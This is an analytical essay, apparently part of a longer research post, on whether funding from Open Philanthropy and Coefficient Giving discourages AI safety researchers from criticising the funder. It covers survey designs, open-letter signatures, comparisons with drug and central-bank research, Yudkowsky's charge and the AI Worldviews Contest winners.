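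Some evidence suggests that fear was not controlling what Green-Lowe wrote. The funding adviser Longview Philanthropy had told CAIP that it would be happy to consider recommending it in future, and he published that email anyway, while saying that he would return to the field full-time if money became available. He did leave most of the grantmakers he discussed unnamed, send the funders advance copies of his last two posts and thank the donors warmly, but good manners could explain these choices as easily as caution.

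One grantmaker who read an advance copy warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the political experts Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire. Someone who accepted that argument might stay silent for the good of the field rather than for the sake of a grant.

A former colleague who also lost a job when CAIP closed later wrote a milder account. The colleague at first believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but decided after talking to people who knew the funding world that this was too strong. The colleague also concluded that CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly, had mattered more than it first seemed. These conversations may have been persuasive, but the colleague also hoped to help start a successor to CAIP, which would need funders. A study that included only the earlier, more prominent account would overstate how critical CAIP's former staff were.

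Green-Lowe's last post also includes a statement that is hard to classify. Apart Research, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was raising money at short notice in 2025 and wrote that it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of the funder's reviews and feedback. Green-Lowe called this a very polite way of saying that Apart didn't know why it wasn't getting more money. If current grantees hedge like this and people who leave don't, a study that counts only blunt criticism will show a sharp rise in criticism when people leave, even if their opinions were visible all along. Hedging may also be a mild form of holding back, so the study should record tone separately from content.

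### Oliver Habryka before and after 2024

Habryka is a better test case than Green-Lowe because Open Philanthropy had funded his organisation, Lightcone, before Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, and we know when he expressed some of his earlier opinions. In October 2022 he wrote a long list of worries about AI safety and effective altruism. The following January he shared it with people who used Lightcone's offices in Berkeley, to help explain why he was closing them. He and a colleague then published the messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

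Habryka feared that much of the work to build up the field, including a lot of his own, was making the world worse. He thought that many people who called themselves alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable. He also wrote that several influential people had asked him to delete or moderate posts on LessWrong, including posts arguing that OpenAI did not take safety seriously.

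He had therefore expressed his pessimism about 20 months before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal in June 2024, and had published it while Lightcone could still get money through Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that funding did not silence him in general. But the messages are mainly about the wider movement and the AI companies, so he may still have been holding back objections to Open Philanthropy in particular.

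After the withdrawal, Habryka criticised the funder directly. He wrote in 2024 that its grantees now had to be people who wouldn't say anything weird or controversial, and that those who failed to take the hint would get less and less money. His own explanation for the shift is that the funder had changed, though it would also be natural to think he spoke this way because he had nothing left to lose. He thought the funder changed between mid-2023 and early 2024, as Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation. He also guessed that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky were still running it.

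One way to test this would be to sort his later criticisms by the date of the conduct he criticised. If he attacked Open Philanthropy in 2025 for a 2021 decision that he had known about but never mentioned, he might have been holding back. If he attacked it for the 2024 withdrawal, he could hardly have done so earlier.

In the early messages, Habryka also doubted his own motives. He suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his community became more professional, and that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. If so, his later criticism could stem partly from an unhappiness that began before he lost the money and had little to do with it.

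### People who left the grantmaker

Four people who left Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving between 2024 and 2026 have written about their departures without turning against the organisation. If 10 per cent of leavers would be critical under agreement and 25 per cent under chilling, as assumed earlier, finding no critics among four favours agreement by only about 2 to 1. Even that ratio assumes the four are typical, but people with friendly things to say may be more willing to write.

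Karnofsky gave his marriage as one reason for leaving in 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he also explains that he was no longer doing much grantmaking. He makes no complaint there, but a co-founder has more reason than most people to protect an organisation's reputation.

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 after almost seven years. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had many flaws but was "a truly rare degree of good", and he didn't list the flaws. He said Anthropic would have to approve anything specifically about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep its communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI. He expected that social pressure might restrict him anyway, and said he would see a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to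 leave. So if he says little about Open Philanthropy in the coming years, his new job could be the cause.

In early 2026 a grantmaker left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team after two and a half years to join Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder. Soon afterwards they wrote a post encouraging others to become grantmakers, and described being "very bullish" on Coefficient Giving. A recruiting post is likely to be positive, and the two funders may need to work together. The grantmaker still reported that plausibly good proposals had failed or waited too long because there weren't enough staff to assess them, and that donors' preferences sometimes ruled out work that a grantmaker believed in. They had not found those preferences a huge problem but knew others who had "much bigger issues" with them. Those people may never write a post, so a study needs a full list of current and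 former staff.

Ajeya Cotra gave two accounts of her departure, about six months apart. She left in late 2025 after more than nine years, and later worked at METR, which according to Habryka had been trying to avoid Open Philanthropy's money. Her manager thought many colleagues would worry about her leaving, and encouraged her to say in her goodbye message that she believed in their work. On its own, that message would be weak evidence of what she thought, because her manager had suggested what to say.

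In *I'm never satisfied* (2026), Cotra wrote that she had meant what she said, but that she had sat at her desk for over an hour, close to tears, trying to write the message. She had first thought of saying that she was leaving because she had failed for years to work out how to be useful, while everyone around her had managed it. In that version she blamed herself, not the organisation, but a researcher who knew only that she had held something back might have guessed that it was criticism of the funder.

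## Comparing funded and unfunded researchers

Comparing AI safety researchers who are paid by a large funder with those who aren't gives a bigger sample than studying people who leave funded roles, since few leave in any one year. But fear, selection and deference can all make funded researchers less critical, so a gap between the groups proves little by itself.

Groups can differ a great deal even when nobody's grant depends on their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two polls that used the same wording to ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

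Selection and deference can also produce agreement together, before anyone has a reason to be afraid. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled the guests. An organiser agreed that the guests shared an outlook, but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

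### Making the groups comparable

The funded and unfunded researchers being compared should be alike in field, seniority and knowledge of the subject. Seniority matters because a tenured professor can speak more freely than someone on a one-year contract, whoever pays them. Knowledge matters too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Safety researchers' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics' averaged 3.27. About 70 per cent of the academics knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off.

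The survey is weak evidence about safety researchers in general. Most of the safety researchers it covered came from one fellowship, and every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests only seven answered. But a difference in knowledge can easily create a gap between larger groups too. Suppose 80 of 100 funded researchers know the subject well, compared with 20 of 100 unfunded ones. In both groups, 10 per cent of the well informed and 40 per cent of the others criticise the funder's strategy. Overall, 16 per cent of funded researchers and 34 per cent of unfunded ones are critics, even though funding makes no difference among researchers who know the subject equally well.

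Matching on knowledge can also hide some of the deference to a funder. If the funder pays for the courses where people learn the subject, and those courses also teach them to trust the funder, then comparing only people who took the courses will miss the deference they learned there. It is safer to report the gap both with and without matching.

Matching funded and unfunded researchers by job and by what they have read can't remove differences in opinion that existed before the grant, because researchers who liked the funder's strategy may have been more likely to apply. If a funder shared its records, applicants who narrowly won a grant could be compared with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been similar when they applied, and their applications might show what they thought at the time. Complaints about the rejection itself would have to be counted separately.

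### Different donors and different degrees of dependence

Comparing grantees whose donors dislike different subjects also sharpens the test. If grantees avoid only the subjects their own donor dislikes, general timidity can't explain their silence.

Central banks provide an example. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, compared 54 studies of quantitative easing and similar policies, in which a central bank buys bonds or lends on a large scale to stimulate the economy. Researchers at most central banks found larger benefits than academics did. The managers of Germany's Bundesbank had publicly criticised the policy, and its researchers put the peak boost to output 0.88 percentage points lower than academics did on average, while researchers at other euro-area central banks put it 0.44 points higher. This is consistent with researchers following their employer's views,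 but only two of the Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. Sceptical economists may also have preferred to work for a sceptical bank.

A similar comparison in AI safety could use grantees of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds in 2024, its grantees gained a new reason to be cautious about the subject, while people funded by Jaan Tallinn did not. The comparison works less well for 2026, because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, supplied almost half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Organisations that take money from both sources don't belong in either group.

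Chilling should also grow with dependence on one funder. For example, 20 per cent of researchers might criticise a funder that supplies less than a tenth of their organisation's budget, 12 per cent might criticise one that supplies about half, and 5 per cent might criticise one that supplies nearly everything. Fear could explain this trend, but so could a funder giving most to the people it agrees with most. It would be more informative if the same staff became more critical after a new donor cut their organisation's dependence from 90 to 40 per cent.

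The share of a budget that a funder provides is only a rough measure of dependence on that funder. An engineer who could join an AI company next month has less to fear from losing a grant than a policy researcher with no other job prospects, even if the same grant pays both salaries.

### Public and confidential answers

The most useful addition is to ask the same people in confidence, because this can distinguish chilling from selection and deference. For example, investigators could ask 100 funded researchers and 100 similar unfunded ones whether the funder's strategy is a mistake, then check what each has said in public.

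| | Call it a mistake in confidence | Also say so in public | Share of dissenters who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 funded researchers | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| 100 unfunded researchers | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 | 18 | |

Fewer funded people disagree with the strategy even in confidence, and that 10-point gap reflects selection or deference. If funded dissenters spoke up as often as unfunded ones, 18 of the 30 would have criticised the strategy in public, and the public gap would be only 6 points. The other 12 points of the public gap arise because funded dissenters speak up less often.

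Ordinary reluctance to speak makes the gap between the two groups smaller in public than in confidence, because it removes more critics from the group that has more of them. Even a public gap equal to the confidential one would therefore suggest extra silence among funded researchers.

The 40-point difference in silence has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 61 points, so a sample of this size could detect a large effect but not measure it precisely. Funded people might also be quieter for a reason unrelated to the funder, such as an employer's rules on public comment. Asking about a control topic would help to show whether they are.

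The method depends on people trusting the survey. If 10 of the 24 silent funded dissenters didn't trust it and pretended to agree, the investigators would count 20 dissenters instead of 30, and the silent share would fall from 80 to 70 per cent. If all 24 pretended, the survey would find no silence, and the whole gap would appear to come from selection. A list experiment, which conceals each person's answer even from the investigators, reduces this problem. The comparison with unfunded researchers can also mislead, since people who hope for a grant may be as careful about what they say as people who have one.

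### What the surveys record

No published survey of AI researchers appears to link people's opinions to the source of their funding. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest recent survey, using 4,260 responses from summer 2024. Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The paper examines whether worries varied with gender, sector and three attitudes, but not with funding. Sector is a poor substitute for funding source, because a university researcher may be funded by a government, a company or a foundation. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found concern about who sets AI research agendas, so a question about funders would have suited the survey.

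Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected anonymous ratings from 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and published the data. Many of the experts are named as co-authors, so anyone could look up who funds them, but nobody can match a name to a rating. Investigators could still compare the share of the panel that expressed a view anonymously with the share of named members who had expressed it publicly.

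The ratings concern risks from AI, not the conduct of funders. The item that came closest to being sensitive for funders was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale for judging harm didn't include AI systems as possible victims. Some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, so low ratings don't show that the panel privately dismissed the subject.

The poll at the February 2026 meeting came closer, because it asked which kinds of work deserved significantly more resources, a question in which large funders have an obvious stake. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent of respondents, although each could choose up to three kinds of work. The published results aren't divided by funding source, and they cover only attendees who agreed to share their answers, which may exclude the most cautious.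 If the organisers can link answers to employers, they could run most of the comparison in the table.

Two smaller projects from 2024 found that researchers would disagree when asked. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally doubted that the field was on track or covered enough approaches. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected, and a field more divided than an outsider might infer. This could mean that public discussion hides some dissent, but the interviewer's expectations don't measure what people had said in public.

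Comparing funded and unfunded researchers requires asking both groups the same question. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, according to Field's summary. That figure and O'Donovan's 3 per cent look very different, but both could be right even for the same people, because someone can think a catastrophe fairly possible and still worry most about misinformation.

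### Who signs open letters

Signatures are easier to use than surveys in one respect, because they come with names. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the signatures by funder. Such a breakdown would be hard to interpret, since a researcher might sign to please one donor or decline to sign to avoid annoying another. Many who didn't sign will have disagreed with the wording or never seen it.

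The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" provides evidence about employees, not grantees. It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 people who had signed by its first day worked at companies building advanced AI. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

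Signing this letter is weak evidence of courage, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement that also supported the letter's aim. Around the same time, Sam Altman told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call.

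Employees who agreed with the letter could therefore sign without much fear, but those who disagreed may have felt some pressure to sign. Willison contrasts this letter with another from that summer, which favoured open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign the second letter and published its own position three days later. Before treating signatures as evidence of what people privately believe, investigators should record what each signatory's employer had said by the date of signing.

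### Joining grants to signatures

Researchers could still use public records to link funding to signatures. They would start with full staff lists for AI safety organisations on the date a letter appeared, so they could count the people who did not sign as well as those who did. They could estimate each organisation's dependence on a funder by comparing the funder's grants, recorded in saved copies of grant databases, with the organisation's total income, which US nonprofits report in their tax returns. They could then match names and employers to the signatures and compare signing rates among people in similar jobs.

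One public overview of technical AI safety research lists the main funders of each line of work alongside people who do it. This is a useful starting point, but the funders listed for a line of work don't necessarily pay everyone listed under it.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, show that researchers can match funders to papers on a large scale. They took funders' names from the acknowledgements of 49,811 AI conference papers and the papers linked to them by citation, then sorted 78,333 names by hand and by computer. They treat their count of funded papers as a minimum, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder. The count also leaves out help such as free computing power or access to a company's models.

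Grant databases have a similar gap, because many payments never appear as grants to the researcher. A foundation may fund the researcher's employer, which pays the salary, or fund small grants through an intermediary such as BlueDot. A commenter on a Transformer article observed that a small organisation often has a larger funder or fiscal sponsor behind it. A fiscal sponsor is a nonprofit that receives money for a project with no legal status of its own, so the database may list the sponsor instead of the project.

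When records miss some payments, the gap between funded and unfunded researchers usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of people who depend on a funder sign a letter it dislikes, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If a quarter of the supposedly unfunded people depend on the funder through an intermediary, the measured rate for the unfunded group falls to 17.5 per cent and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Investigators can reduce the error by asking organisations where their money comes from, and should put people whose funding remains unclear in a separate group.

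### Gaps measured in other fields

Medicine has the most evidence on how much findings vary with funding. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did better on one of them, concealing who received which treatment.

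The reviewers also found that results and conclusions agreed only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in the others. This is closer to evidence of holding back, because readers can check the authors' conclusions against their own data. But the finding comes from only six papers, and it can't show what authors privately thought, since someone who honestly believed in a drug might also write an over-generous conclusion. Commercial sponsors are also a poor guide to philanthropic ones.

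The central bank comparison is closer to a funder judging its own strategy. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect of quantitative easing on output, while only half of the academic papers did. The gap tended to be larger when central bankers wrote without academic co-authors, as expected if dependence mattered. Among 27 central bankers whose careers Fabo and colleagues could follow, those who reported larger effects on output tended to do better afterwards, by a little over half a rank for each standard deviation in reported effect.

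The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Weale and Wieladek reanalysed the data in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023), using methods that give less weight to extreme results. On one measure, the gap in estimated effects on output fell from 0.16 to 0.06 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The central bankers' more positive language and the link with careers remained. Weale and Wieladek disclosed that both had written papers in the original sample. In a follow-up also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues replied that the extreme results came from respectable and influential papers. They found a gap in the same direction across the whole range of results, but it was mostly not statistically significant.

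None of this shows that central bankers hid their real estimates. Fabo and colleagues accept that people who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks. Their paper is also slight evidence against silence, since two of its four authors work for central banks and the European Central Bank published it in its own series.

Research on technology companies has measured citations, which are less direct evidence of what researchers think. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers funded by industry had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The share of citations that went to industry-funded papers was also about 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than in papers generally. Gnewuch and Ruas call this insularity, although the other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more. Better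 equipment or more popular topics could explain much of the difference in citation counts, and those counts can't show whether an author left out an objection.

An unfunded comparison group may be hard to find in some parts of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies can shape a field through selection alone, even if every researcher they fund speaks freely.

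## Checking whether funded work leans toward the funder's view

The studies of drug trials and central banks compared funded research with independent research. Forecasts allow a stricter check, because they can eventually be compared with what happened. If money changes what researchers say, the forecasts a funder pays for should err toward the funder's view. The dissent the funder rewards should also lean mostly in one direction, since a funder that dislikes one kind of criticism may welcome another.

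Let E be the estimate that the evidence supports, F the funder's estimate and W the estimate in the funded work. The lean of the funded work is

(W − E) / (F − E).

Suppose the evidence supports a 40 per cent chance of some event and the funder says 20 per cent. Funded work that gives 30 per cent has a lean of 0.5, as we would expect if researchers shaded their answers to suit the funder. At 45 per cent the lean is −0.25, because the work is further from the funder's view than the evidence is. At 10 per cent the lean is 1.5, which a wish to agree with the funder can't explain, because researchers with that motive would have stopped at 20. If the funder's estimate matches the evidence, F − E is zero and the test doesn't work, because researchers would give the same answer whether they were pleasing the funder or following the evidence.

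Selection and deference can also produce a lean between 0 and 1, so that result alone wouldn't show that anyone was hiding a view. A lean outside that range doesn't fit any of the three explanations well.

### What Open Philanthropy thought

Investigators should decide what the funder's view, F, is before they read the funded work, using documents older than that work. This can be hard because a funder may not claim a single view. When Open Philanthropy listed its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, it said that it had no institutional view and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. But dated statements by its senior people narrow down what F could be. Many of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

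| Date | Who | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Holden Karnofsky | More than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Even odds of transformative AI by 2050 |
| November 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 |
| August 2022 | Karnofsky | Little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% |
| 2022 | Cotra | Takeover more likely than not if companies race ahead without specific countermeasures |

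Cotra's 2020 estimate comes from a report known as "biological anchors". It used comparisons with biology, such as the learning a human brain does in a lifetime, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much, as algorithms improved, computing got cheaper and budgets grew.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky opened *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December 2025 by asking readers to prove him wrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had overestimated how long powerful AI would take to arrive and underestimated the risk of ruin, and that their views had controlled funding and crowded out sounder ones. His main examples were Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5 per cent. He said he would change his mind if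 people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had held real power over Open Philanthropy's money or publicity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but not if their dissent had only been tolerated in conversation.

When someone asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of earnest researchers, Yudkowsky suggested two ways. The funder selects people, and researchers know implicitly "where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed, although only the second could involve chilling. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he extended the charge to the grantmaker's own staff, who he thought were earnest but had underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

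Some replies accepted part of his description. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that by 2020 the funder roughly expected powerful AI in 30 years and put the risk of ruin at 10 per cent. But this person doubted that those beliefs much affected grants for technical research. Almost everyone, the researcher argued, prefers to prepare for cases where AI comes sooner or is more dangerous, because those are easier to influence. Another commenter thought most AI safety money had gone to such cases. Karnofsky replied that a 10 to 50 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2036 had seemed like plenty to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

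If they are right, it is unclear what a grantee would have had to write to please the funder. A funder whose central estimate for AI's arrival is 2050, but which spends its money in case AI arrives in 2030, might be equally happy to read that AI is probably decades away or that it could arrive very soon. The test works better on narrow questions that the funder and the funded researchers both answered with a number.

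Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff there to draw curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The dates by which they gave it even odds were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median is 2034, 16 years before Cotra's date, although the institute received Open Philanthropy grants. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford. It is weaker evidence about flattery, since Cotra had not yet written her report and the staff were not drawing the curves for a funder. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report.

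### The forecasting tournament

Yudkowsky gave an example of funded work that produced the answer the funder wanted. A funder could hire superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, who would tell it that AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter took this as a reference to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity.

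That commenter replied that the superforecasters had erred in the opposite direction from what would flatter Open Philanthropy. One question, which *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reproduces, was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters predicted $35 million, $100 million and $300 million. Cotra's report had projected $1 billion for 2025. The years don't quite match, but if the superforecasters' figure had grown by the same percentage each year from 2024 to 2030, it would have been about $42 million in 2025, or one twenty-fourth of Cotra's. People who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, and so would people it had chosen because they shared its views.

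The commenter also questioned the 1 per cent figure, and read the tournament's report as implying at least 5 per cent. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, have since reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters' figure was therefore between Yudkowsky's and the commenter's. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky was right that the superforecasters had been far too doubtful.

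It is less clear what Open Philanthropy would have said about the medal. The commenter guessed 8 per cent, borrowing a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If the guess is right and the evidence in 2022 supported a higher figure, say 16 per cent, the superforecasters' lean is

(2.3 − 16) / (8 − 16) ≈ 1.7.

They erred in the same direction as the funder, but by much more. The subject experts' figure, 8.6 per cent, almost exactly matched the funder's guess. The experts may have known more about Open Philanthropy's thinking, or they and the funder may have relied on the same evidence.

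An honest mistake could easily have produced the superforecasters' numbers. The tournament's report gives one ordinary reason why they forecast low training costs, which is that those costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Yudkowsky later suggested that superforecasters might have overused the rule that nothing ever happens. That can't fully explain their errors, because they also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

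Treating the tournament as funded work is also problematic. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) states that Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, which ended in October 2022. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The organisers may have hoped for a grant, but that is a weaker motive than protecting one, and the forecasters had even less reason to care.

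Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, described a better example. He had commissioned forecasts of AI progress that also turned out much too low. The commenter who mentioned them had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name and university, and thought it had not paid for them. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the money had gone straight to the forecasting company Hypermind. So the forecasts were funded, and again their error was not one that would have flattered the funder. The progress surprised even some forecasters who specialised in AI, whom Steinhardt had consulted as a check. Anyone using a grants database to sort work by funder would have wrongly counted these forecasts as not funded by Open Philanthropy.

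### Dissent on the cautious side

Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy was already too cautious in its estimates of how soon AI would come and how dangerous it would be, and that the disagreement it wanted to hear came from people who were even more cautious. He compared this to criticising Stalin by saying that the country needs two Stalins. Such critics let an institution look open-minded without threatening it. The superforecasters or their organisers could have sensed which kind of disagreement would be welcome, which would explain a lean above 1.

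The commenter replied that this was a more complicated theory than "Open Philanthropy rewards agreement", and saw no reason to give it a high initial probability. Someone could just as plausibly argue the opposite, that a badly run funder would want forecasters more extreme than itself so that its own views looked moderate. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters were honest but worse than Open Philanthropy at predicting AI.

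Karnofsky's statements fit the theory poorly. Describing his views as of November 2021, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. He could sympathise with someone who said 40 or 50 per cent, but would struggle to see why anyone said less than 10. For 2060 he accepted anything from 25 to 75 per cent. So for 2036 he was far more open to people who expected AI sooner than to people who expected it later. But Yudkowsky's theory is about what the organisation rewarded, and a leader can sincerely welcome a view that his organisation never funds.

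### Who won the Worldviews Contest

Yudkowsky's evidence about rewards came from an essay contest. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Schukraft (2022) said in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. When the contest opened the following March, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on two questions. The questions were how likely AGI was by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of it.

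Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not aim their essays at any one person's beliefs. But it published the range of the judges' estimates, about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and 5 to 50 per cent on the second, and said that its published work broadly represented the judges' views. An entrant who wanted to flatter the panel could use this information to tailor an essay to it.

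The organisers received 135 essays. A first coding of the winners can use their titles:

| Winning essay | Prize | Direction suggested by the title |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and the EMH (on financial markets not expecting AGI within 30 years) | $50,000 | Later AI |
| Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn (a feared sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to survive) | $50,000 | Lower risk |
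| Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors | $37,500 | Unclear |
| Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe | $25,000 | Lower risk |
| 'Dissolving' AI Risk – Parameter Uncertainty in AI Future Forecasting | $25,000 | Unclear, though "dissolving" hints at lower risk |

Four of the six winning entries clearly lean toward less worry about AI risk, and none leans toward more. Schukraft described the winning entries in general as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, which removes most of the doubt about the other two. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for the tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its own views. The prizes for dissent total $300,000, apparently all of it for work that leans toward less worry.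 When the judges chose, ChatGPT had already made short timelines respectable, so they had less reason than before to find an alarming essay embarrassing.

How surprising this is depends on how many of the 135 essays were on the cautious side. If 68 were, and the judges had picked six winners at random, the chance of all six being cautious would be about 1.5 per cent. If 100 were, the chance would be about 16 per cent. The forum's page for the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists at least one essay on the other side, by Greg Colbourn, which argues that doom is the default outcome of AGI. Nobody appears to have published a count of the essays on each side.

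Schukraft said the contest was meant to attract challenges, so it was natural for the winners to disagree with the judges. This explains why they disagreed but not why they all disagreed in the same direction, because an essay arguing that the risk was 90 per cent would also have challenged a panel whose estimates went no higher than 50 per cent. A better defence is that Open Philanthropy was already more worried about AI than most people, as the tournament suggests, so most of the good arguments it had not yet taken into account may have come from the less worried side.

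According to the announcement of the winners, the judges did not endorse every argument, liked some entries for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected, and thought a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. These are good reasons not to treat the prizes as a record of what Open Philanthropy believed. They do less to explain why the winning dissents all leaned the same way, since an alarming essay can also state its conclusion clearly. Whatever the judges intended, a researcher looking at the list for hints about what the funder liked would still have seen only one kind of dissent win.

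The entries could settle much of this. Readers who don't know which essays won could score all of them for quality, while other people record whether each one is alarming or cautious. If alarming essays won less often than cautious ones with the same scores, Yudkowsky's theory would have real support. If the cautious essays were better or much more numerous, the theory would lose its best evidence.

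### The funder's own reports

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote its reports, so they belong under F rather than W. But Yudkowsky has accused the grantmaker of bending its beliefs to suit its funders and friends, which makes it worth checking whether the reports' conclusions fit their evidence.

One way to check for a lean is to examine the inputs to funded work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky objected that if one method can give either date, people probably start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

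One commenter quoted Cotra's assumptions about how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress in all six versions of her forecast, with halving times of two to three and a half years. Over a decade, halving every 16 months cuts the requirement about 180-fold, while halving every two years cuts it 32-fold and every three years only tenfold. All six assumptions therefore put AI later than the study's rate would.

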